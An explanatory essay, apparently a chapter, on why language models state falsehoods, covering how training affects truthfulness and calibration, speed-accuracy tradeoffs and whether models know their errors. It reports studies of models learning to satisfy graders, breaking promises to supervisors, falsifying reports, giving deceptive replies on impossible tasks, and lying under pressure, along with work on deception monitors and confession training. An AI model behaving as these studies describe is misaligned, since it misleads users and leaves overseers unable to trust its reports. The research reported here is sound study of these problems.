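Training on human preferences has also made models more truthful. OpenAI reported this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and the company's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) later credited post-training with improving GPT-4 on measures of factuality. Post-training barely changed the model's average score on multiple-choice exam questions, which rose from 73.7 to 74.0 percent, so the gain in factuality probably came from using the same knowledge better rather than from adding much more.

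Research on open models from the same period suggests the opposite. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) reports that accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by an average of 25 percent during post-training. But most of the drop came while the models were learning to imitate sample replies, before they were trained on preferences. Someone comparing only the pretrained and finished models would have wrongly blamed preference training for most of the drop.

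GPT-4's calibration got worse after post-training, even though its exam scores held steady. The usual measure of calibration, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. On a set of multiple-choice questions, OpenAI found that this average gap was 0.7 percentage points before post-training and 7.4 after.

Calibration can worsen while accuracy stays the same or improves, because the two kinds of training reward confidence differently. Suppose that answer A is right 60 percent of the time for questions of a certain kind, and answer B the other 40 percent. If a model gives A with probability *q*, its average loss in pretraining is

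−0.6 ln *q* − 0.4 ln(1 − *q*)

This is lowest when *q* is 0.6, so pretraining teaches the model to match the true odds. If training then gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*), which is highest when *q* is 1. A model that always answers A is right 60 percent of the time, up from 52 percent when *q* is 0.6, but it looks completely certain because its answers never vary.

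Nakkiran and colleagues found this pattern in three versions of a small Mistral model. The pretrained version and one further trained only to imitate sample replies were fairly well calibrated. A third version, also trained directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, was clearly overconfident. An older study, *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023), found nearly the opposite. Imitating sample replies significantly damaged calibration, especially with poorly matched synthetic data, and RLHF afterwards added little further damage. So stages other than preference training can also make a model overconfident.

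More recent models have the same problem. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) measured calibration errors of 30 to 47 percentage points for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 assistants on TruthfulQA. That benchmark was designed to mislead, so these errors can't be compared directly with GPT-4's 7.4 points. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that rewarding right answers in mathematics increased overconfidence, but the models it tested already had calibration errors of more than 30 points before that training.

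Part of the problem may come from the chat format. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), assistants are much more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) identifies this as a basic cause of assistants' poor calibration and proposes a fix that needs no retraining.

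### What decides the direction

The formula for how training shifts a model's answers towards higher rewards also explains why truthfulness can go either way. Let *k* be the strength of training (the inverse of the penalty β for drifting from the original model), and let *q* be the share of the model's answers that are true. Differentiating the formula gives

d*q*/d*k* = *q*(1 − *q*) × (average reward of true answers − average reward of false answers)

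Training therefore makes a model more truthful as long as its current true answers receive more reward, on average, than its false ones. This difference in average reward can change during training because the model's answers change.

Suppose a model starts out giving three kinds of answer. Careful true answers earn a reward of 2, sloppy false ones earn 0, and persuasive false ones earn 3 because raters miss the error. The table shows what happens as training gets stronger.

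| Strength *k* | Careful and true (%) | Sloppy and false (%) | Persuasive and false (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 50 | 5 |
| 1 | 69 | 10 | 21 |
| 2 | 54 | 1 | 45 |
| 3 | 31 | 0 | 69 |

At first, most false answers are sloppy and get low ratings, so training makes the model more truthful. By *k* = 1, the sloppy answers are mostly gone, and the remaining false ones are rated about as highly as the true ones. More training then makes the model less truthful, although the raters and their standards have not changed. A developer would therefore report an improvement if they measured truthfulness only at *k* = 1, but a decline if they measured it only at *k* = 3. This may be one reason published results disagree, though nobody has shown that it explains the difference between GPT-4 and the models that got worse.

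The most important feature of the reward is whether it falls when an answer is false. In Wen and colleagues' study, programs passed two easy tests without being correct, but basing the reward on all the tests improved them. Timing also matters, because someone who rates a recommendation before the product arrives can only reward how good it sounds. The reward must also make admitting ignorance worthwhile. In the marketplace, "I don't know whether it has that feature" would have disappointed a customer who was easily pleased by a yes.

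When a user states a fact correctly, a model can be both warm and truthful by agreeing, so warmth reduces accuracy mainly when the user is wrong or vulnerable. A model could learn to be both warm and accurate if its training data included warm replies that also corrected the user. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest using replies from skilled therapists, but they haven't tested whether this would preserve accuracy.

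### Learning what the grader wants

In all of these experiments, the model may only have learned habits that happened to earn rewards. A model could also learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader (whatever scores its outputs, usually an automated process) rewards and providing it. If a model learns this strategy, its honesty will depend on whether it expects the grader to reward honesty.

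Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of each checkpoint and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other set, the grader rewarded honesty, while the leadership demanded finishing the task at all costs.

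Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, though it could not finish its coding task without it. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing (%) | Grader rewards honesty (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late in training | 87 | 9 | 78 |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at about the same high rate before it saw any documents. So the main effect of the documents was to make it much more honest when they described a grader that rewarded honesty, even though leadership in that version wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model could falsify figures in a regulatory report, gave a similar result.

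Højmark and colleagues also tested whether the late checkpoint had simply absorbed the documents better, using documents about harmless preferences in coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Later checkpoints increasingly followed the grader when its preferences conflicted with those of users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law, but the results changed much less when the conflict was between any two of those three. A general improvement in learning from documents should have affected both cases.

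The researchers also tested two open models that another group had trained to cheat on programming tests. On one style preference, the grader's influence rose from 33 to 86 points in one model, but only from 2 to 15 in the other. This supports the idea that rewards can teach a model to follow the grader, though the effect varies widely.

The evidence about o3 comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks. The checkpoints had no safety training, so they may behave differently from the o3 that OpenAI released. Breaking a promise is also different from getting a fact wrong, and Højmark and colleagues did not test factual questions. We therefore can't tell from their results whether a tendency to follow the grader is part of why the released o3 made more false claims about people than the earlier o1.

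## Do quicker and shorter answers cost accuracy?

Developers want replies to be quick and cheap as well as pleasing. Every word a model writes, including reasoning the user may never see, takes computing time. Giskard, a Paris company that tests AI systems, observed that many applications favour short answers to reduce delays and costs, according to *Asking AI Chatbots for Short Answers Can Increase Hallucinations*.

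A developer can make replies faster or cheaper in four main ways. The model can reason less before answering, which gives it less chance to recover a half-remembered fact or catch a mistake. It can answer without searching the web, relying on what it learned in training. The developer can use a smaller model, which has usually stored fewer facts. Or the model can write a shorter reply, which may leave no room for a correction or a caveat.

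The developer fixes a model's size before training, and training shapes how long it reasons, how readily it searches and how much it writes. People can also change these behaviors when the model is in use. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles* lists five reasoning levels for that model, from "none" to "xhigh", and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) describes settings that control the mix of quality, cost and latency (the delay before a reply). A user who turns search off may get more false answers, but the model's training hasn't changed, so this is not a trained tradeoff.

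A model can answer faster without doing less work. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, GPT-5.5 has a Fast mode that generates text 1.5 times faster for 2.5 times the price.

### Less reasoning

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used two main versions of it. One, gpt-5-main, answers quickly, and the other, gpt-5-thinking, reasons at length first. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares them on prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations, with search available. An AI grader with web access looked for factual errors, and it agreed with human checkers on 75 percent of claims. The results below come from the card's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. They also cover two older models, o3, which reasons before answering, and GPT-4o, which doesn't.

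| Model | Wrong claims (% of all claims) | Replies with a major error (%) | Correct claims per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6 | 11.6 | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7 | 22.0 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9 | 20.6 | 6.8 |

The reasoning version of GPT-5 made less than half as many errors as the quick version. But they are separate models, so differences in training may explain part of the gap. In the older pair of models, reasoning made almost no difference.

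Without search, the results are more mixed. On SimpleQA's short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking got 55 percent right and 40 percent wrong, while gpt-5-main got 46 percent right and 47 percent wrong. OpenAI also asked for long answers about concepts and objects, and for biographies of notable people. According to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, 3.7 percent of gpt-5-thinking's claims in the biographies were wrong, compared with 6.9 percent for gpt-5-main. But gpt-5-main, the quicker model, did slightly better on the other two topics, with error rates of 0.8 percent on concepts and 1.3 percent on objects, compared with 1.1 and 1.4 percent for gpt-5-thinking.

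Models that reason before answering can even make far more errors than models that don't. Among the older models, 24.2 percent of o3's claims in the biographies were wrong, compared with 5.6 percent of GPT-4o's. If a model has learned to make bold claims, more reasoning won't necessarily stop it from making them.

Comparing a single model at different reasoning levels is cleaner. On the AA-Omniscience benchmark, which tests recall without search, Jackson and colleagues report an accuracy of 67 percent for Claude Fable 5.1 at its maximum level and 66 percent one level below. GPT-6 Astra's net score (right answers minus wrong ones) was 44 at "high" and 43 at "xhigh". In the benchmark's first results, also from Jackson and colleagues, GPT-5 ranked among the ten most accurate of the 36 models even at its minimal level.

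These results seem to conflict with those of Calderon and colleagues, who found that reasoning more than halved the share of facts that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 failed to recall. But their study compared reasoning with answering directly, while the Fable and Astra figures compare a lot of reasoning with even more. Both results can be true if a little reasoning helps a model recall a fact it has learned, and further reasoning can't supply one it never learned.

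Quick answers are also becoming more accurate. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, with the largest improvements at very low latency and reasoning settings. Users therefore probably give up less accuracy for a quick reply than they used to.

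### No web search

OpenAI ran the biography test both with and without search, so the two results can be compared for the same model. The figures with search come from OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. The table shows the percentage of claims that were wrong.

| Model | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 3.7 | 1.0 |
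| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 7.8 | 2.1 |
| o3 | 24.2 | 5.7 |
| o4-mini | 37.7 | 5.1 |

Search cut every model's error rate by about three quarters or more. With search, the nano model made fewer errors than the full gpt-5-thinking did without it. But the grader also checked claims on the web, so it may have missed errors that a model copied from a page the grader also relied on.

In long answers about concepts, gpt-5-thinking rarely erred even without search, which lowered its error rate only from 1.1 to 0.7 percent. Search prevents more errors on questions about obscure people than on questions about well-known ideas.

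Later figures also show lower hallucination rates with browsing. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post citing Mashable's report of OpenAI's figures, gives GPT-5.2 Thinking an average hallucination rate of 10.9 percent, and a lower rate with browsing. AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%, new data shows* gives 5.8 percent for replies with at least one major error. If the 10.9 percent is also a share of replies and the 5.8 percent is for browsing, browsing roughly halved the rate. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a rate below 1 percent with browsing in each of five areas, including law, tax and news.

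Error rates from different releases are not comparable. AIgazine reports a major-error rate of 7.3 percent for the original GPT-5 Thinking, whereas OpenAI's August chart shows 4.8 percent, probably because the prompts or the grading had changed.

Google DeepMind's factuality benchmark, FACTS, tests search and memory separately, with different questions for each. Google DeepMind (2025) found that Gemini 3 Pro made 55 percent fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the search questions and 35 percent fewer on the memory questions. The Decoder reports that GPT-5 scored 77.7 percent on the search part and 55.8 percent on the memory part. Some of that 22-point gap may come from the difference in questions.

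A search tool helps only if it works and the model uses it well. When OpenAI deliberately broke the browsing tool, o3 gave deceptive replies 61 percent of the time and gpt-5-thinking did so 11 percent of the time. Jackson and colleagues also point out that a model needs some knowledge to search efficiently, for example to understand an acronym in the question.

### A smaller model

Small models store less knowledge, but they don't necessarily make more false statements. On SimpleQA without search, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 percent of the questions right and 26 percent wrong, and left about half unanswered. The full model got 55 percent right and 40 percent wrong. GPT-5-mini also made far fewer errors than o4-mini in Kalai and colleagues' test because it often abstained.

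Jackson and colleagues found a similar pattern across companies. Larger models were more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates (wrong answers as a share of all replies that were not correct). Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, had an accuracy of 16 percent and a hallucination rate of 26 percent. GPT-5 at high effort had an accuracy of 39 percent and a hallucination rate of 81 percent. Haiku therefore gave wrong answers to about 22 percent of all questions and GPT-5 to about 49 percent, although GPT-5 cost substantially more to run. Across all the models, those with higher net scores still tended to cost more.

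Haiku's abstentions may not satisfy a user who needs an answer. But a cheap model that abstains can pass the question to a search engine or a larger model, while a wrong answer gives no sign that it needs checking.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (August 2026) tested a larger model, Sol, and a smaller one, Luna, at their lowest reasoning settings. Sol's factual error rate was about 60 percent lower than that of the previous default, GPT-5.5 Instant, on all three sets of difficult prompts. Luna's was over 60 percent lower on the set of medical, legal and financial prompts but only about 30 percent lower on the other two, where it made roughly 1.75 times as many errors as Sol.

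According to Werth, in *Google refuses to disclose Gemini 3.5 Flash hallucination rates, raising transparency concerns*, Google declined to disclose how often Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of its fast models, hallucinates.

### Shorter replies

The best-known test of brevity is Phare, a set of multilingual safety tests that Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues ran on 17 models (*Phare*, 2025). The hallucination part now has about 6,000 private test items and 2,800 public ones, according to Giskard. One comparison gave the models either a neutral system instruction or one that asked for concise answers. Giskard's *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* reports that simple changes like this strongly affected how often models hallucinated.

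When told to be concise, models scored up to 20 points lower on resistance to hallucination. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score dropped from 84 to 64 percent and GPT-4o's from 74 to 63 percent. If the score is the share of answers without a false statement, Gemini's error rate more than doubled, from 16 to 36 percent.

The likely explanation, The Decoder reports, is that correcting a mistake often takes more words than accepting it. If a user asks for a one-line explanation of why a king abdicated when he actually died on the throne, a model can invent a reason in five words, but it needs more to explain that he never abdicated. Models like GPT-4o also have no separate reasoning stage, so asking them to write less leaves them less room to work out the answer.

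Phare tested an instruction rather than a training reward, and its largest published drops are for models that are now old. In a later round, Giskard (2025) found that newer models resisted hallucination no better than models from a year and a half earlier. That result covers hallucination in general, so it doesn't show whether newer models are still as sensitive to requests for brevity.

Some independent evidence links shorter answers to errors. In their study of warmth, Ibrahim and colleagues found slightly more errors in shorter replies. OpenAI found a much larger effect when it asked models about images it had removed. Some prompts had strict output requirements, such as "Only output an integer", which left no way to mention that the image was missing. GPT-5.2 Thinking failed on 88.8 percent of the strict prompts and 54 percent of the lenient ones. GPT-5.1 Thinking failed on about 34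 percent of each.

GPT-5.1's results show that a strict format doesn't have to produce more false answers. OpenAI's explanation is that GPT-5.2 prioritized following the instruction over abstaining. This looks like behavior learned in training, but OpenAI didn't retrain the model with a different reward to check.

Long answers are also risky because they contain more claims. If each claim has an independent 2 percent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is about 10 percent in a reply with five claims and 33 percent in a reply with 20. In OpenAI's tests on typical ChatGPT prompts, o3 and GPT-4o had nearly the same share of wrong claims, but o3 made more claims, and slightly more of its replies contained a major error. Shorter answers will therefore look more beneficial to a developer who measures the share of replies with errors than to one who measures the share of claims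 that are wrong.

Shorter answers can also be better. HealthBench Professional grades answers to clinicians' questions, and a longer answer has more chances to meet its criteria, so OpenAI deducts 1.47 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Before this deduction, GPT-6 Astra scored 68.2 with answers averaging 3,185 characters, while GPT-5.5 scored 57.2 with answers averaging 3,818. The test measures overall quality and not just factual errors, and Astra is a more capable model, but OpenAI evidently didn't have to make answers longer to improve them.

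### How training can teach haste

HealthBench's deduction applies only to test scores, but a developer can build a similar one into the training reward. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one or "I don't know", minus a penalty for every 1,000 tokens of reasoning. It has a 40 percent chance of being right if it answers at once and a 55 percent chance if it reasons for 4,000 tokens first. The table shows the average reward. In the last column, a wrong answer also loses a point.

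| Choice | Penalty of 0.02 | Penalty of 0.05 | Penalty of 0.05, wrong answers cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| Reason, then answer | 0.47 | 0.35 | −0.10 |
| Say "I don't know" at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training favours reasoning over a quick guess only if reasoning raises the chance of a right answer by more than the total length penalty. It does so when the penalty is 0.02 per 1,000 tokens, but at 0.05 training favours the guess, and the error rate rises from 45 to 60 percent. If wrong answers also lose a point, training with the same length penalty favours abstaining. So a length penalty is most likely to produce false answers when the rest of the reward encourages guessing.

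A length penalty can also do the most damage on the hardest problems. The GRPO algorithm reinforces attempts that score above their group's average. If all eight attempts in a group are wrong, they normally all score zero and the model learns nothing from them. With a length penalty, the shortest wrong attempt scores highest, so training reinforces giving up early. A developer can avoid this by applying the penalty only to correct attempts.

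A penalty for each web search works the same way. If a search subtracts 0.05 from the reward, it raises the expected reward only when it raises the chance of a right answer by more than five percentage points. If most of the training questions have answers that never change and that the model remembers well, it will learn to search rarely. It may then fail to search when asked a question whose answer does change, such as who the prime minister is.

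Developers do not appear to have published a reversal test of either penalty for their commercial models, so the evidence that length penalties cause factual errors in chatbots is much weaker than the evidence that search prevents such errors.

### Choosing between fast and slow

When ChatGPT users didn't choose between GPT-5's fast and slow models themselves, a router chose for them, based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needed and any explicit request to think hard. OpenAI continuously trained the router on when users switched models, which responses they preferred and how often answers proved correct. The first two signals don't reflect errors that users don't notice. Someone who believes a false date has no reason to switch to the slower model, so training may lead the router to keep sending similar questions to the fast one. Measured correctness can counter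 this, but OpenAI doesn't say how much weight each signal gets. Once users reached their usage limit, ChatGPT switched to smaller versions of both models.

The August 2026 update gave paying users a slider for how much effort ChatGPT puts into a reply. The vast majority of usage is still at the lowest reasoning settings, which give quick answers, so OpenAI ran its safety tests at those settings.

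In an invented example, a developer can answer 1,000 questions with a fast setting, a slow setting, or a router that sends the 200 hardest questions to the slow setting and the rest to the fast one. The fast setting makes 100 errors on the full set, 60 of them on the 200 hardest questions. The slow setting makes half as many errors on every kind of question.

| Setting | Computing cost | Total waiting time | Errors per 1,000 questions |
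|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (3 seconds each) | $2.00 | 50 minutes | 100 |
| Slow (30 seconds each) | $20.00 | 8 hours 20 minutes | 50 |
| Routed | $5.60 | 2 hours 20 minutes | 70 |

If users' waiting time is worth $20 an hour, replacing the fast setting with the router costs $33.60 in computing and waiting and prevents 30 errors, or $1.12 per error. Sending the remaining 800 questions to the slow setting as well prevents another 20 errors at $6.72 each. Paying $6.72 to prevent an error would be worthwhile for questions about drug doses but not for film trivia.

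The developer pays for the computing, while users wait for the answers and deal with the errors. If the developer considered only its computing bill, it would always choose the fast setting. The developer has a reason to pay for slower answers only if users notice the errors and leave, or if it cares about the errors for some other reason.

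## Do models know when their answers are false?

If a model states a falsehood despite having the right answer, or some sign that its own answer is unreliable, ignorance can't fully explain the error, and training may be part of the cause.

"Knowing" can mean two things. A model might be able to give the right answer under other conditions, as with the many Wikipedia facts that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored but couldn't always recall. Or it might not have the right answer but still process a guess differently from a fact, and that difference could be enough for it to say "I don't know".

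### Asking the model again

The simplest test is to show a model its own answer and ask whether it is true. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 paper from Anthropic, tried this with models of up to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, word problems, code and story completion. Answers that the largest model rated more than 50 percent likely to be true were right more often than its answers overall. The model judged an answer more accurately after seeing several others it had given to the same question.

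The researchers also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. Models trained on trivia could partly tell which maths and code questions they would get right, but their confidence there was poorly calibrated. A model could do well on this test just by learning which questions are hard for everyone, so the researchers compared two equally capable models with different pretraining data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's, which suggests that the models have a little self-knowledge.

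Another method is to compare repeated answers to the same question. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) sampled 30 answers to each trivia question from small open models. On some questions a model gave more than ten different answers, and on others it switched between the right answer and a wrong one. Sometimes it gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. Comparing answers can reveal guesses that vary, but it can't distinguish an error the model makes every time from a correct answer.

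Kalai and colleagues' consistency check found many errors in larger models, but it also removed some correct answers, so inconsistent answers suggest an error but don't prove one.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, examined the probabilities behind models' answers and often found the right answer among the likelier candidates, even when the model answered wrongly or said it was unsure. Prompts that allowed "unsure" could suppress right answers in which the model had little confidence. But a model that gives the right answer a probability of, say, 20 percent can hardly be said to know it.

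Researchers who blame errors on missing knowledge often haven't tested whether different prompts would help. Kim and colleagues reviewed papers from five major AI conferences and found that 15 percent concluded that reducing errors required new knowledge, at least in part. In nearly three quarters of those papers, the researchers had never tested different prompts.

### Probing internal activity

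Each layer of a model represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, on these numbers to predict whether an answer is wrong. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, using ten sets of questions. The probes worked best on the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut.

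The table shows how well different methods separated right from wrong trivia answers. Each figure is the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Signal | Mistral 7B assistant | Llama 3 8B assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own verdict when asked | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Lowest score the model gave any token in the answer | 0.75 | 0.79 |
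| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Even before the models began to answer, their activations contained some information about whether they would get the question right. But the best probe beat a simple reading of the output scores by only 10 points for Mistral and 4 for Llama.

A probe with a score of 0.85 also makes many mistakes. If its outputs for right and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width, it could flag about 77 percent of the wrong answers, along with 23 percent of the right ones. For a model with 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, abstaining on every flagged answer would remove about 23 wrong answers and 16 right ones.

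The probes had two larger weaknesses. When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one kind of task and tested it on another, it rarely did better than the output scores. Probes could also predict when a model would give many different answers (0.84 to 0.90), but they were much worse at predicting when it would keep repeating the same error (0.59 to 0.67). Repeated errors are also the hardest to detect from the model's answers alone.

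A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects, just as a doctor can spot anaemia from a patient's pale skin without the patient knowing. Researchers also disagree about what probes detect. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true. If so, a probe could miss an error that the model recalls as readily as a fact. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) tested 12 models of up to 70 billion parameters and found two sources for the signal that probes detect. One depends on information flowing from the question, and the other on the generated answer alone.

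### Right answers that models don't give

Probes can also help find the right answer. Orgad and colleagues used a probe to choose among a model's 30 answers to each question. The probe's choices raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points for some groups of questions on which the model had no clear preference for the right answer. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes more extreme cases, in which a model ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate but never gave it in 1,000 attempts.

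Calderon and colleagues suggest that whether such knowledge stays hidden may depend on the prompt. For example, a model may be able to say that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, but not which band played its first gig there. In their tests, models struggled with these reversed questions, but when given multiple choices, they recognized the right answer as well as they did for the original questions.

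Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, studied how a right answer gets lost. A model gives each possible next token a score and, in its simplest setting, picks the highest. The margin is

margin = score of the right answer's first token − score of its strongest rival

If the margin is −1, the rival is *e* (about 2.7) times as likely as the right token. In small open models, Ruscio and Thompson could often detect the right token in the middle layers even when the model finally ranked another token first. They then raised the model's internal support for the right token to the level typical of its successful answers. In most of the models, this put the right token first in more than half of the failures, but most of the full answers were still wrong. The edit also requires knowing the right answer, so it helps explain errors but can't prevent them in a chatbot.

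A model's activations might distinguish such cases from plain ignorance. Simhi and colleagues found that simple classifiers could do this moderately well. However, different models made errors on different questions even when they knew the same facts, so a list of risky questions for one model wouldn't carry over to another.

### When familiarity switches off "I can't answer"

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a mechanism that helps determine whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question. The model declines by default because a group of internal features, patterns of activity that correspond to concepts, pushes it to say that it has too little information. When a question is about someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known answer" features suppress this group and the model answers. When asked about the unknown name Michael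 Batkin, it declines. The researchers tested this explanation by activating the "known answer" features for Batkin, and the model then said, quite consistently, that he plays chess.

The default seems to come from post-training. When given an unfinished sentence about Batkin's sport without the chat format, the model completed it with "pickleball".

The mechanism can also fail without any interference. When asked to name a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave a famous paper that he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about a less well-known researcher. The familiarity features were weakly active for Karpathy, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer the question about him too. In this case, the mechanism responded to a familiar name rather than to whether the model knew the particular fact, so the model wasn't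 hiding a doubt.

Rewarding a model for answering could make this mechanism easier to switch off, which is one way training could produce false answers. Anthropic didn't compare versions trained on different rewards to test this. Its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and takes a few hours of human work each time. In one experiment, activating the "unknown name" features unexpectedly didn't make the model decline the question about Jordan. The study shows how some false answers arise but not how common they are.

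### Doubts in written reasoning

With reasoning models, researchers can compare the written reasoning with the final reply. In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI counts a reply as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. In conversations representative of real use, an automated monitor flagged about 4.8 percent of o3's replies and 2.1 percent of gpt-5-thinking's.

On OpenAI's test set, the monitor caught 84 percent of the deceptive replies, and 81 percent of the replies it flagged were deceptive. If the same were true of real conversations, false alarms and misses would nearly cancel out, and the deception rates would be about 4.6 and 2.0 percent. But the 81 percent depends on how common deception was in the test set, which OpenAI doesn't report. If deception was much more common there than in real use, a larger share of the real flags would be false alarms.

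Not every flagged reply contains a factual error either, since one category covers replies that leave out required citations. For its GPT-5.4 Thinking system card, OpenAI repeated the deception tests and added two behaviours it had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking: requesting unnecessary confirmations and using a calculator tool to avoid citations.

Impossible tasks give clearer evidence. OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about charts, and o3 gave deceptive replies to 87 percent of them, compared with 9 percent for gpt-5-thinking. Missing knowledge about the world can't explain these replies, because the models only had to report that there was no image. On coding tasks, some of which had obstacles the models couldn't overcome, the rates were 47 percent for o3 and 17 percent for gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI had rewarded gpt-5-thinking for admitting that it couldn't complete such tasks,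 which probably explains much of the improvement, though the two models also differ in other ways.

According to OpenAI, reinforcement learning can teach a model to be overconfident or to trick fallible graders, even when its reasoning shows uncertainty, because successful attempts earn a high reward. This fits Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that reasoning models often wrote down doubts that they left out of their final answers.

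But written reasoning isn't a reliable record of what a model computes. When Anthropic asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, the model claimed to have calculated it, but the researchers found no internal evidence of a calculation. Likewise, a model may express doubt only because it has learned to include such phrases, and it can be uncertain without writing so.

### Saying what the model doesn't believe

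A model that repeats a common misconception may be wrong but honest. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, separated honesty from accuracy by asking for the same information with and without pressure to lie. They asked a neutral question three times, added two indirect questions if the answer was yes or no, and treated a consistent answer as the model's belief. They then gave the model a task that encouraged a false statement, such as writing a press release for an organization with something to hide. They counted a statement that contradicted the belief as a lie, but did not count an evasive reply as one.

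Grok 2 lied in 63 percent of 1,500 examples, GPT-4o in 44.5 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 percent. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). Ren and colleagues conclude that honesty probably depends more on design decisions and fine-tuning than on general ability, but they didn't retrain a model to test which decisions mattered.

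After the pressure was removed, GPT-4o was asked whether it had lied, and its answers agreed with the benchmark's result in 83.6 percent of cases. Automated scoring matched human labels 86.4 percent of the time.

These rates don't apply to ordinary questions, because Ren and colleagues designed the situations to produce lies. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of situation, including requests for disinformation and requests to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods. A model that writes disinformation on request is not deceiving the person who asked for it, though it may help deceive others. The tested models are old, but Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) will still assert some claims it knows to be false when a system prompt asks it to.

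### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to report on its own answers. After the model replies, a system message prompts it to list the instructions it should have followed, state whether it followed each one, and note anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores this confession only for honesty. The score never affects the reward for the original answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting a fault.

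In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its reasoning that the counts might not be exact. It then labelled the first sentence "(12)", although that sentence has 11 words. In its confession, the model wrote that it had not followed the instruction.

On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4 percent of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those in which it followed its instructions. If it broke instructions in 20 percent of cases, it would have failed to confess 22 percent of its violations, but if it did so in 60 percent, the share would be only 7 percent.

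OpenAI also trained the model with a weak grader that it could fool. The model's answers got worse while appearing to improve, but its confessions became more honest, and by the end it admitted nearly every failure. This suggests that a model can still report a fault that a reward has taught it to commit.

A confession doesn't prove that the model knew about the fault while answering, since it may have checked its work only when asked. When the model failed to confess, the cause was almost always genuine confusion, such as not realizing it had made a mistake. Confessions are therefore least likely to reveal factual errors the model makes confidently. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept, with limited data and computing power.

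### Hallucination, lie or bullshit?

Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what to call a model's false statements, partly because each word implies something different about the model.

| Word | What must be true of the model |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | It presents a plausible falsehood as fact, whatever its internal state. |
| Lie | It believes the statement is false and intends someone to accept it as true. |
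| Bullshit | It is indifferent to whether the statement is true. |

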